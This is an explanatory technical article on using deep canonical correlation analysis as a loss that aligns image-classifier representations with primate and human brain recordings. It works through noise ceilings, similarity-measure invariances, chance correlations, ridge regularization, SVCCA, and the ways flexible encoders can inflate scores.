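# Deep canonical correlation analysis as a loss for aligning neural networks with brain recordings

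## Comparing a network's activations with brain recordings

Deep canonical correlation analysis (Deep CCA) finds what two sets of measurements of the same things have in common. It passes each set through its own neural network and trains the two networks so that their outputs correlate as strongly as possible. In *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022) applied it to the activations of an image classifier and the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex to the same images. They included the correlation in the classifier's training objective, which pushed the classifier's representations of images closer to those in the monkeys' visual cortex.

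### Two matrices with matching rows

An artificial neural network for vision passes the pixel values of an image through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. One layer's activations in response to many images form a matrix with one row per image and one column per unit. Brain recordings take the same form, with one column per recorded neuron. Researchers call such a pattern of activity a representation, and the two matrices are two views of the same stimuli, the network view and the brain view.

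A made-up example with three images, two neurons and four units is small enough to follow by hand:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Wolf | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Teapot | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The rows match because each one corresponds to an image the experimenter chose, but the columns have no such correspondence. Neuron 1 need not correspond to unit 1, the numbers of neurons and units differ, and several units together may do what one neuron does. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, point out that comparing activity patterns directly would first require a mapping from neurons to units, which is hard to establish and generally takes a separate set of data. They add that the same difficulty arises when comparing two people's brains.

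Pirlot and colleagues used recordings from ten sessions with three monkeys. Each session recorded about 100 neurons, and they assumed that these were a different group every time, even within the same monkey. They reduced each session to 80 principal components, the weighted mixtures of neurons that capture most of the variation, and placed the ten blocks side by side. The resulting brain view had 956 rows, one per image, and 800 columns, one per component. The recorded neurons also responded to only part of the visual field, whereas a network layer covers the whole image.

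### What the recordings contain

The monkey data came from Utah arrays in V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Utah arrays are small grids of electrodes that surgeons insert into the cortex to pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal. Each entry in the matrix is usually the number of spikes in a short window after the image appears. A newer and much larger dataset, described by Papale, Wang and colleagues in *An extensive dataset of spiking activity*, also covers V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), later stages that respond to more complex shapes and to objects. It contains responses to more than 25,000 natural images. According to Ciferri, Ferrante and Toschi (2026), in *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data*, the recordings came from 15 Utah arrays in two macaques, with about 2,000 channels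 sampled 30,000 times a second.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is often used with human volunteers because it needs no surgery. The scanner measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels, which replace neurons as the columns of the matrix. The signal is far blurrier than recordings of individual neurons, since each voxel averages over tens of thousands of them (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, 2024). In *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience*, St-Laurent, Pinsard and colleagues (2026) scanned four people with voxels 2 millimetres wide and obtained one image of the brain every 1.49 seconds.

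With either method, responses to the same image vary between presentations, because neurons fire differently each time and the instruments add noise. Experimenters therefore repeat images and average the responses. If the noise is independent across presentations, averaging over *n* presentations divides its variance by *n*. But recording time is limited, so each repeat leaves less time for new images, and teams have balanced the two differently. The V1 data behind the Deep CCA experiment contain 20 presentations of each image. St-Laurent and colleagues showed each person up to 4,320 images, most of them three times. In the large macaque collection, most images appeared once, and only 100 test images had 30 repeats each.

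Whatever noise remains limits how well any model can do. The noise ceiling is the highest score that a perfect model could reach, given the variability of the recordings. St-Laurent and colleagues estimate it for each voxel from the repeats. They take the variance across presentations of the same image as noise and attribute the rest of the variance to the image. With *s* as the ratio of the signal's standard deviation to the noise's, the ceiling in per cent of variance is

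$$100 \times \frac{s^2}{s^2 + 1/n}$$

If a quarter of a voxel's variance on a single presentation comes from the image and the rest is noise, *s*² is one third. The ceiling is then 25% with one presentation, 50% with three and 87% with twenty. A model that explains 40% of the variance is therefore close to the ceiling with three presentations but far below it with twenty. In the real data, each participant's highest voxel ceiling was between 54% and 74%.

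The estimate depends on separating signal from noise. Drowsiness and wandering attention change the brain's response from trial to trial, and these changes count as noise even though they are real brain activity. St-Laurent and colleagues left out images for which a participant did not press a button on one of the three trials, in case the participant had not been paying attention.

### Similarity matrices and invariance

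One way around the mismatched columns is to compare the images with each other inside each system first, and to compare the systems only afterwards. The table of these comparisons, with a row and a column for every image, is called a similarity matrix. A common choice for its entries is cosine similarity: multiply two rows entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the lengths of both rows. For the two neurons' responses to the dog and the wolf this gives (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96. The matrix is symmetric and has ones on its diagonal, so three images leave three numbers to compute:

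| Pair | Brain similarity | Network similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Wolf and teapot | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Dog and teapot | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The brain data has two columns and the network data has four, but both produce three-by-three matrices that can be compared entry by entry. In this example, both matrices rank the pairs in the same order. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two such matrices, and centered kernel alignment (CKA) computes their overlap. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Deep CCA extends, instead uses the original columns and finds weighted combinations of them that correlate across the two datasets.

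These methods can give different results on the same data, largely because they are unaffected by different changes to it. A measure is invariant to a change if the change leaves its score the same. Cosine similarity is invariant to multiplying every spike count in the example by ten, because it disregards the length of a row. It is also invariant to rotating the data, which replaces the two neurons with two mixtures of them but keeps all lengths and angles. Doubling neuron 2 alone, however, raises the brain similarity of dog and teapot from 0.60 to 0.83, even though no information is lost and halving the column would restore the original data. This doubling would not change CCA's score, because CCA is invariant to all invertible linear maps, meaning any reweighting and mixing of columns that can be undone.

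Other measures ignore different changes in the activity. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a popular distance, one minus the correlation between two activity patterns, that ignores the overall level of activity, so adding the same amount to every neuron's response doesn't change it. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines several measures, including Procrustes distance and linear regression. Procrustes distance uses the rotation or reflection that best aligns one activity matrix with the other, while linear regression allows any linear map that predicts one from the other.

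It is not obvious how many differences between a network and a brain recording a similarity measure should ignore. Electrodes record an arbitrary handful of neurons, some of which fire much more than others, and it seems wrong to give a network a lower score for failing to reproduce the accidents of that sample. This is a reason to ignore more differences, but a measure that ignores many of them will rate many systems as similar. There is some evidence of this problem. In the work surveyed in *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), models that differed in many respects got similar brain-alignment scores, so the measures may be poor at distinguishing more brain-like models from less brain-like ones. Cloos and colleagues compared a set of recurrent networks, which process sequences, with recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys. Different measures gave different rankings of how closely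 the networks resembled the data, so calling a network "brain-like" means little without naming the measure used.

### From a measure to a loss

Most of these scores were first used to evaluate networks that had already been trained. After training a network, a researcher freezes its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), shows it the images from the brain experiment and computes the score.

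A loss, by contrast, is a number that training tries to make small, and it changes the network. For a classifier the usual loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss is the list of slopes that tell how much the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight. Training computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves every weight a small step downhill, and repeats this many thousands of times. Any similarity score with a usable gradient can join in:

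total loss = classification loss − weight × similarity to the brain

The extra term is a regularizer, a part of the loss that favours some kinds of solution on grounds other than how well they fit the labels. When it favours resemblance to recorded brain activity, it is a brain-data loss. The researcher sets its weight by hand. A weight of zero gives ordinary training, and too high a weight can mean that training does little to improve classification.

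Cloos and colleagues started from a matrix of random noise with the same dimensions as a neural recording and adjusted its entries, following only the gradient of the similarity score, until the score came close to its maximum. Optimization with enough freedom can therefore produce a high score. Once a network has been trained to raise a score, that score is no longer independent evidence that the network has become like a brain. Any benefit has to be shown another way, usually by testing the network on held-out data, examples it never saw in training. At that stage the network works from images alone and no longer needs the recordings.

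### Why train on brain data

Brain data is most attractive where machine vision still fails. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models, from small, fast ones to the strongest available, 544 questions that people find easy. An AI judge traced 73% of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, and a second AI judge put the share at 72%. The share is high partly because 58% of the questions came with an image. But models were least accurate on the vision questions, where people did best, and longer reasoning helped far less with images than with text. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, perception was again the largest cause of failure, at 53%. Neither benchmark involved networks trained on brain data, so these results don't show whether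 such training would reduce the errors.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that is too small for people to notice but is chosen to make a network answer wrongly. Mineault and colleagues show a standard classifier that confidently labels a photograph of a chihuahua a microwave after such a change. They favour the explanation that images contain many features that predict the label well in the training data but fail under slight changes, and that nothing in training discourages a network from using them. Evolution, they argue, has selected visual systems that generalize robustly in the real world. If brain recordings carry traces of the features that brains use, a loss based on those recordings might steer a network towards them. But after running their own simulations, Mineault and colleagues described the direct path from neural data to robust networks as "rather narrow".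 They also noted that most studies had compared brain-trained networks with ordinary ones, not with networks trained specifically to resist attack. The hope that brain data can improve networks has persisted, and *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026), which is mainly about how such data should be gathered and controlled, describes research in which it acts as "a form of supervision to guide learning".

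People also want networks whose mistakes make sense. Mistaking an otter for a seal is a smaller error than mistaking it for a truck, so Pirlot and colleagues counted such near misses separately. Robustness alone might not make a network's mistakes more sensible. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) collects evidence suggesting that adversarially robust networks may still not use human-like features unless they are explicitly aligned with humans.

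Pirlot and colleagues had another reason to try, because earlier work had found that as networks got better at recognizing objects, their representations came to resemble the primate visual system more closely. They asked whether greater resemblance would in turn improve recognition. It might not, since better training could produce both without either causing the other. The pattern also has exceptions. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) compared networks with fMRI data from three people over the course of training and found that the match to V1 fell under all four learning rules tested. This result held after the later correction of an error affecting two of the rules. The evidence on robustness is also mixed. Hoak and colleagues (2025) studied 118 vision models and found, according to the summary in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), that the more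 human-aligned models tended to resist adversarial perturbations better, but that the relationship depended on how alignment was measured.

In *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026) raise the most direct doubts about training on neural recordings. They accept that several studies have reported gains, but describe the gains as often small and hard to interpret. They suggest that some of the gains may have little to do with how the brain represents images, because almost any extra constraint on a network can act as a regularizer and improve it a little.

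## How canonical correlation analysis scores similarity

CCA first finds the weighted sum of network units and the weighted sum of neurons that correlate most strongly across the images. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until there are as many pairs as there are units or neurons, whichever are fewer. The correlations of these pairs are the canonical correlations, and the similarity score is their sum or average. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, trace the idea to Jordan in 1875 and Hotelling in 1936.

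### From two weighted sums to one matrix

Let *x* be the activations of the network's units for one image and *y* the responses of the neurons. A list of weights *w*₁, one per unit, turns *x* into a single number, and a list *w*₂ does the same for *y*. Repeating this for every image gives two columns of numbers, the projections of the two views. Their correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma_{12}\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma_{11}\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma_{22}\, w_2}}$$

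Here Σ₁₁ contains the variances of the units and their covariances with each other, Σ₂₂ contains the same for the neurons, and the cross-covariance Σ₁₂ contains the covariance of every unit with every neuron. The numerator is the covariance of the two projections, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

Doubling all the weights in *w*₁ doubles the numerator and the denominator, so the correlation stays the same and the best weights are not unique. Andrew, Arora and colleagues (2013), in *Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis*, the paper that introduced Deep CCA, remove this freedom by requiring both projections to have a variance of 1. The denominator is then 1 as well, and the task is to make the numerator as large as possible under the constraints

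$$w_1^\top \Sigma_{11}\, w_1 = w_2^\top \Sigma_{22}\, w_2 = 1$$

These constraints are awkward because they depend on the covariances. Whitening gets rid of this dependence. It rescales and rotates each view so that every direction has unit variance and no two directions correlate, which amounts to multiplying the data by the inverse square root of its covariance matrix. (This is the matrix that gives the inverse when multiplied by itself.) In terms of the new weights *u* = Σ₁₁^(1/2) *w*₁ and *v* = Σ₂₂^(1/2) *w*₂, the constraints only say that *u* and *v* have length 1, and the quantity to maximize becomes *u*ᵀ*Tv*, with

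$$T = \Sigma_{11}^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_{12}\, \Sigma_{22}^{-1/2}$$

*T* is the cross-covariance of the whitened views. All its entries are correlations, because whitened directions have unit variance.

The canonical correlations come from the singular value decomposition of *T*, which factors the matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The singular values are the amounts of stretch. The largest value that *u*ᵀ*Tv* can take is the largest singular value, so this is the first canonical correlation. Each later pair of projections must be uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, which in the whitened data means that its *u* and *v* are perpendicular to the earlier ones. The remaining canonical correlations are therefore the other singular values in descending order. With 100 units and 40 neurons there are 40 canonical correlations, all between 0 and 1. Multiplying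 *u* and *v* by the inverse square roots of the covariance matrices recovers the weights on the original units and neurons.

### A worked example

Take two units with variances 4 and 1, and two neurons with variances 9 and 1. Assume that the units don't covary with each other, that the neurons don't either, and that each unit covaries with only one neuron:

$$\Sigma_{11} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \Sigma_{22} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \Sigma_{12} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

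Inverse square roots are easy for diagonal matrices, because they only require dividing by standard deviations. The first entry of *T* is 4.8 / (2 × 3) = 0.8 and the second is 0.3 / (1 × 1) = 0.3, so

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values of a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries are those entries, so the canonical correlations are 0.8 and 0.3. Their sum is 1.1 and their mean is 0.55. The best projections use only the first unit and the first neuron. Adding up the two units and adding up the two neurons, for example, gives projections with a lower correlation of 5.1 / √(5 × 10), or 0.72.

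Multiplying the first unit's activations by ten raises its variance from 4 to 400 and its covariance with the first neuron from 4.8 to 48. The first entry of *T* is then 48 / (20 × 3), which is still 0.8.

Mixing the units makes no difference either. If the sum of both units replaces the first unit, *T* is no longer diagonal, but Bykhovskaya and Gorin give a formula that avoids square roots. The squared canonical correlations are the eigenvalues of

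$$\Sigma_{11}^{-1}\, \Sigma_{12}\, \Sigma_{22}^{-1}\, \Sigma_{12}^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0 \\ -0.55 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix}$$

For a triangular matrix like this one, the eigenvalues are on the diagonal. Their square roots are again 0.8 and 0.3.

Applying an invertible linear map to either view leaves the canonical correlations unchanged. Each column of a view is a list of *n* numbers, one per image, and can be pictured as an arrow in *n*-dimensional space. The weighted sums of a view's columns form a subspace, such as a plane through the origin. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two views' subspaces, and an invertible map changes the arrows that span a subspace but not the subspace itself.

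Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) wanted this invariance in *SVCCA* so that they could compare layers and networks whose units don't correspond. The next layer of a network also starts with weighted sums of its inputs, so changing its weights can undo any invertible mixing and keep the network's output the same.

### High correlations by chance

Researchers estimate the covariances from a limited number of images. CCA then uses the weights that maximize the correlation on those images, including any chance correlation, so the score is too high.

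In the earlier example with the dog, wolf and teapot, the score is perfect whether or not the network and the brain represent the images similarly. Subtracting the mean from a column makes its three entries add up to zero, so only two of them can vary freely. Weighted sums of the two neurons can therefore reproduce any centered pattern over the three images, including the pattern of each unit. Both canonical correlations are 1, and they would still be 1 if we swapped the brain's responses to the dog and the teapot.

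With *n* images, the columns can vary in only *n* − 1 dimensions once their means are subtracted. If a view has that many independent columns, they span the whole space, and every canonical correlation is 1. Chapman, Lawry Aguila and Wells (2023), in *Unconstrained Stochastic CCA*, call this "arbitrary correlations of 1 and meaningless directions". Even with fewer columns, some correlations are 1 if the dimensions of the two views add up to more than *n* − 1, because the two subspaces then have to overlap. For example, with 15 images and ten independent columns in each view, the subspaces share at least 10 + 10 − 14 = 6 dimensions, so at least six of the ten correlations are exactly 1.

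More images reduce the inflation, but slowly. Suppose both views are independent Gaussian noise, with ten columns each and 50 images. After centring, each column points in a random direction in 49 dimensions. On average, 10/49 of its squared length lies within the other view's ten-dimensional subspace, so the mean squared canonical correlation is 10/49, or about 0.20, although the true value is zero.

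The largest correlation is much higher than the average. For large numbers of columns and images, the squared correlations of independent views follow a fixed distribution, named after Wachter, with sharp edges. If both views have *p* columns and *a* = *p*/(*n* − 1) is below one half, the upper edge is 4*a*(1 − *a*). With ten columns and 50 images this is 0.65, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.81. Since ten is not a large number of columns, the largest correlation usually falls a little short of the edge, at about 0.76. For two views of pure noise with ten columns each, the figures are:

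| Images | Mean squared canonical correlation | Upper edge of the correlations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

If a layer of up to 800 units contained only random numbers, its mean squared correlation with Pirlot and colleagues' 956-by-800 matrix of monkey recordings under plain CCA would still be about 800/955, or 0.84. If the layer had more than 155 independent units, some of the correlations would be exactly 1.

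Weak but real correlations can also be hard to distinguish from accidental ones. *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors* (2017) studies views whose dimensions grow in proportion to the number of samples. If a true correlation is below a certain threshold, the largest sample correlations fluctuate just as they do for independent data, so their size does not reveal it.

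Studies that relate people's brain scans to their behaviour or symptoms have run into these problems. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* collects 100 CCA results from 31 publications, most of them with fewer than ten samples per feature. The samples-per-feature ratio alone accounted for 83% of the variance in the reported correlations, even though the studies used different kinds of data. Most of the results were compatible with true correlations anywhere between 0 and about 0.5. In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, the first two canonical correlations between brain connectivity and symptoms were 0.99 and 0.98, but fell to about zero on people left out of the fit. That analysis had about 1.3 subjects per variable. It had also used the same people to select, from about 30,000 connectivity measures, the 150 that correlated best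 with the symptoms, which inflates the score further.

The most direct way to check a fitted correlation is to test it on held-out data. *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile* does this with data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. As the number of people grew, the correlation fell on the data used for fitting and rose on the held-out data, reaching 0.33 in the full group. The held-out correlation was significantly higher than with permuted data only when there were at least 487 people.

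### The ridge term

The usual remedy within CCA itself is to add a small constant *r* to every variance before inverting the covariance matrices:

$$\hat\Sigma_{11} = \frac{1}{n-1}\, X^\top X + r\, I$$

*X* is the centred matrix of activations and *I* is the identity matrix. The brain view has its own ridge term. If there are more columns than images, some weighted sums of the columns have no variance, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. Adding the ridge term guarantees that an inverse exists. It also makes it harder to get a high score from directions that hardly vary, which is why Andrew and colleagues recommend it to guard against spurious correlations.

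In the worked example, a ridge of 1 on both sides raises the units' variances to 5 and 2 and the neurons' variances to 10 and 2. The first canonical correlation falls from 0.8 to 4.8 / √(5 × 10), or 0.68, and the second falls from 0.3 to 0.3 / √(2 × 2), or 0.15. The second loses half its value because its unit and neuron have low variances. This reduction would be useful if they contained only noise, but a weak, genuine signal would shrink just as much.

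The ridge also makes the score sensitive to the scale of the activations. Multiplying the first unit by ten raises the score from 0.68 to 0.76, because the unit's variance grows from 4 to 400 and the ridge of 1 becomes much smaller relative to it. In training, a network could therefore raise the score just by making its activations larger. Andrew and colleagues also include a penalty on large weights in their objective, which should limit this.

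With a ridge *r*, the scores are also no longer correlations. For example, when *r* is 1, a unit with variance 1 scores only 0.5 when compared with itself. As *r* grows, the variances matter less and the method approaches partial least squares, which finds projections with high covariance instead of high correlation.

The researcher has to choose *r*. For images of handwritten digits, Andrew and colleagues tried values from 10⁻⁸ to 10 with linear CCA and kept those that gave the highest correlation on separate data. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) object that such searches take a lot of computation, that the result depends on the sample size, and that regularization makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous. These are serious drawbacks for a similarity measure, but they matter less for a training loss, which has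 to change the network in a useful way and doesn't need a value that is easy to interpret.

### SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

Neuroscientists used CCA to compare modelled with measured brain activity before machine-learning researchers applied it to pairs of deep networks. Raghu and colleagues popularized it in machine learning in 2017 with singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which reduces each layer to the directions that explain 99% of its variance, runs CCA on the reduced layers, and averages the correlations. The reduction removes directions that are constant or contain only faint noise.

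They justify the first step with an example of three layers. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layer B has 200, of which 50 match A and 150 are noise. Layer C also has 200, of which 50 match A and 150 contain different, useful information. Plain CCA gives fifty correlations of 1 both for A with B and for A with C. If the noise in B is faint, the reduction leaves B with about 50 directions and C with 200, so the difference between them becomes visible. The average correlation is still the same for both pairs, because it divides by the size of the smaller layer, which is 50 each time.

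Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to show that the lower layers of a network reach their final form earlier in training than most higher layers. They also found that 25 directions in a 512-unit layer were enough to classify images almost as accurately as the whole layer.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, argued that a plain average of the canonical correlations gives too much weight to unimportant directions. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end. Many of the correlations were still changing long after performance had levelled off, which suggested that those directions were noise the network did not need. A plain average therefore tends to underestimate similarity.

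Their projection-weighted CCA replaces it with a weighted average. If *h*ᵢ is the *i*-th canonical projection of a layer and *z*ⱼ is the column of its *j*-th unit, the weight of the *i*-th correlation is proportional to

$$\alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j \rangle|$$

The angle brackets stand for multiplying two columns entry by entry and adding up the products. A projection that accounts for a lot of the layer's activity therefore gets a large weight.

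In the worked example, the two projections are the two units divided by their standard deviations, 2 and 1. The weights are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, and the score is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.3, or 0.63, compared with a plain mean of 0.55. The score depends on which view supplies the weights, since taking them from the neurons, whose standard deviations are 3 and 1, gives 0.68. It also depends on scale, since multiplying the second unit by ten lowers the score from 0.63 to 0.38.

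Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial data with 200 units and 2,000 data points. Two layers shared some dimensions, and the remaining dimensions were faint noise. As the proportion of noise grew, the plain average fell well below the true similarity and SVCCA did somewhat better, while the weighted average stayed largely stable. They also considered Bartlett's test, which estimates how many of the correlations are statistically significant so that the average can leave out the rest, but judged that it required a lot of computation.

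Morcos and colleagues then trained groups of networks of different widths. The networks that ended up more similar to each other also classified new images more accurately, with a correlation of −0.96 between the distance separating networks and their test accuracy. They suggested that future work might turn this observation into a regularizer. However, they meant similarity between artificial networks rather than between networks and brains. The correlation also doesn't show that making networks more similar would improve them.

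### The case against full invariance

Kornblith and colleagues proved in 2019 that no measure with CCA's invariance can be informative when a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are examples. Let *X* and *Y* be two representations of the same *n* images, each with *p* columns and with *n* linearly independent rows, which requires *p* to be at least *n*. Let *s* be any similarity measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps of its first argument. Then, for every third representation *Z*,

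$$s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)$$

To prove this, we extend *X* to a square, invertible matrix *X*′, adding rows perpendicular to its existing rows if *p* is larger than *n*, and extend *Y* to *Y*′ in the same way. If *A* is the inverse of *X*′ multiplied by *Y*′, then *X*′*A* = *Y*′, and the first *n* rows of this equation are *XA* = *Y*. Since *A* is invertible, a measure that doesn't change under invertible linear maps must give *X* and *Y* the same similarity to *Z*. If *Z* is a set of brain recordings, a trained network and a random one would get the same score for similarity to the brain.

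This part of the argument applies only to wide representations and small datasets, but Kornblith and colleagues also object to the invariance when there are plenty of examples. CCA gives all directions in a representation equal importance, regardless of their variance, but training by gradient descent does not. In a linear network, the simplest case, gradient descent learns the directions of highest variance first. Networks that start from different random weights also develop similar high-variance directions, so the scale of a direction contains information that CCA discards.

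Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity measures on ten copies of a small image classifier, each trained from different starting weights. For each layer of one copy, a good measure should give its highest score to the corresponding layer of another copy. The mean canonical correlation did so in 1.4% of cases, the mean squared correlation in 10.6%, projection-weighted CCA in 11.1%, SVCCA in at most 15.1%, and linear regression in 45.4%. CKA, the measure they proposed, reached 99.3% in its linear form.

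CCA did much better in the same paper's tests on Transformers trained to translate from English to German, where all the measures did well. Depending on where in the layer the activations came from, the mean squared canonical correlation found the right match in 88% to 95% of cases, and linear CKA in 74% to 96%. These comparisons used 75,804 words and word fragments, and all the layers had the same width. Equal width may have helped, since chance correlations are higher for wider layers and could make a wide layer look like the best match for everything. CCA's poor results on the image classifier are therefore weaker evidence against it than they first appear. CKA has drawn criticism too, and the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists a paper on its "inadequacy" as a measure of similarity in deep learning.

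The theorem still holds, and its relevance to a brain-data loss depends on how many images are used to compute each score. With training batches of a hundred images, a layer with thousands of units has far too many for plain CCA to distinguish one representation from another. CCA then needs a strong ridge term or a much smaller set of outputs to correlate.

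## What deep canonical correlation analysis adds

Deep CCA runs CCA on the outputs of two neural networks instead of on the measurements. The networks can condense thousands of units or neurons into a few dozen outputs, and they can find relationships that no weighted sum captures. The networks also make the score harder to interpret, because they may produce part of the correlation themselves.

### Two encoders and one objective

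Andrew and colleagues give each view its own encoder network. Each layer of an encoder multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for every unit and applies a nonlinear function *s*:

$$h_1 = s(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad h_2 = s(W_2 h_1 + b_2), \qquad \dots$$

The two encoders can differ in width and depth, but both end in the same number of outputs, *o*. The outputs for all stimuli form two new matrices, *H*₁ and *H*₂, with *o* columns each. The rest is CCA with a ridge term, as before, and the objective is the sum of the canonical correlations ρᵢ of the outputs:

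$$\text{corr}(H_1, H_2) = \sum_{i=1}^{o} \rho_i$$

Training adjusts the weights of both encoders to maximize the sum, which can't exceed *o*. CCA requires each encoder's projections to be uncorrelated with one another, so an encoder can't raise the sum by repeating one good feature in all its outputs.

The output dimensions come in no particular order, so after training, Andrew and colleagues run ordinary CCA on the outputs for the training data to sort the dimensions from most to least correlated. They then apply the same weights to the outputs for the test data. Without hidden layers or nonlinear functions, the method reduces to linear CCA.

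### Comparison with linear and kernel CCA

Kernel CCA, an older nonlinear method, uses a kernel, a fixed formula for how similar two inputs are. With a Gaussian kernel, for example, similarity falls off with the squared distance between the inputs. Each projection is a weighted sum of an input's similarities to all the training examples, and solving an eigenvalue problem gives the best weights directly. Deep CCA searches for its network weights step by step and may not find the best ones.

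But kernel CCA needs a matrix with a row and a column for every training example, and it needs those examples again to process a new input. It also can't learn its own features, because the researcher chooses the kernel in advance and tunes only a few settings. For the 956 images in the monkey V1 data, the matrix would have fewer than a million entries, so memory and computation are hardly obstacles. Deep CCA's ability to learn features is the more important difference there.

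Andrew and colleagues first compared the methods on handwritten digits. They cut each image down the middle and used the two 392-pixel halves as the views. They trained on 54,000 digits, chose the settings on 6,000 others and measured the total correlation over 50 dimensions on 10,000 held-out digits. The Deep CCA encoders had one hidden layer each.

Their other dataset recorded people speaking with eight small pellets attached to their lips, tongue and jaw. One view described the sound over seven successive time frames in 273 numbers, and the other described the positions of the pellets in 112. Each speaker contributed about 50,000 frames. In each of five runs, 60% of the utterances served for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. The table gives the total test correlation over 50 dimensions, so the maximum is 50:

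| Method | Split digits | Speech (range over five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CCA | 28.0 | 15.8–16.9 |
| Kernel CCA, Gaussian kernel | 33.0 | 25.3–30.8 |
| Kernel CCA, polynomial kernel | – | 29.1–34.0 |
| Deep CCA | 39.7 | 34.0–39.4 |

On the digits, the average correlation per dimension was 0.56 with linear CCA and 0.79 with Deep CCA. On the speech data, linear CCA found less than half as much total correlation as Deep CCA in every run. Kernel CCA found slightly more correlation than Deep CCA in the first few dimensions, probably because Deep CCA optimizes the sum over all outputs rather than the strongest correlations. When Deep CCA had only two or three outputs, it found more correlation than kernel CCA did in its top two or three dimensions.

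Memorization can't explain these results, since the test data was held out. However, both experiments had tens of thousands of training examples, many more than the V1 data has. Andrew and colleagues also measured only correlation and left it to later work to test whether the outputs were useful for other tasks.

### Relationships that linear CCA misses

Suppose that a network unit has the activations −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for five images, and that a neuron's response is always the square of the activation: 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The response follows exactly from the activation, but linear CCA gives a score of 0, because the positive and negative products in the covariance cancel. The same happens for any *x* with a distribution symmetric about zero:

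$$\text{cov}(x, x^2) = E[x^3] - E[x]\,E[x^2] = 0$$

Deep CCA can find the relationship with a very small encoder. If one hidden unit computes max(*x*, 0) and another computes max(−*x*, 0), their sum is the absolute value of *x*, which has a correlation of 0.96 with the neuron's response. With two more hidden units, the encoder can reproduce the square for these five images, which raises the score to 1. The example is plausible because complex cells in V1 respond to an edge in much the same way whichever side is brighter.

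Deep CCA measures only what the two views share, so a perfect score doesn't mean that they contain the same information. The neuron's response depends on the size of *x* but not its sign, and adding outputs to the encoders wouldn't show that the sign is missing. Every function of the response is also a function of *x*, so if *x* varies continuously, flexible encoders can find as many uncorrelated pairs of features as they have outputs, all with a correlation of 1.

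### Why the score depends on the encoders

A high correlation between two transformed views shows that the transformations agree, but Karakasis and Saad (2026) warn in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* that this agreement "can be manufactured by the transformations themselves". In the extreme case, the encoders work as look-up tables. If no two images produce the same pattern in either view, one encoder can assign an arbitrary number to each network pattern, and the other can assign the same number to the brain pattern for the same image. The correlation is then 1, and it would still be 1 if we shuffled the brain responses and trained the encoders again.

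The outputs don't even have to distinguish most of the images. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Generalized Canonical Correlation Analysis*, point out that encoders with *o* outputs can map all but *o* + 1 samples to zero and still satisfy the objective perfectly. With ten outputs, the encoders could reach the maximum score while mapping every image but eleven to zero.

Testing on held-out images rules out encoders that act as look-up tables, since these fail on new inputs, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. If both views contain enough information to identify the image, encoders with unlimited capacity and training data could compute any property of the image, such as its average brightness, from either view. Their outputs would then be perfectly correlated on new images too. The raw pixels would score at least as well as any network layer, because a layer's activations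 are a function of the pixels. The score would therefore not measure how brain-like the network was.

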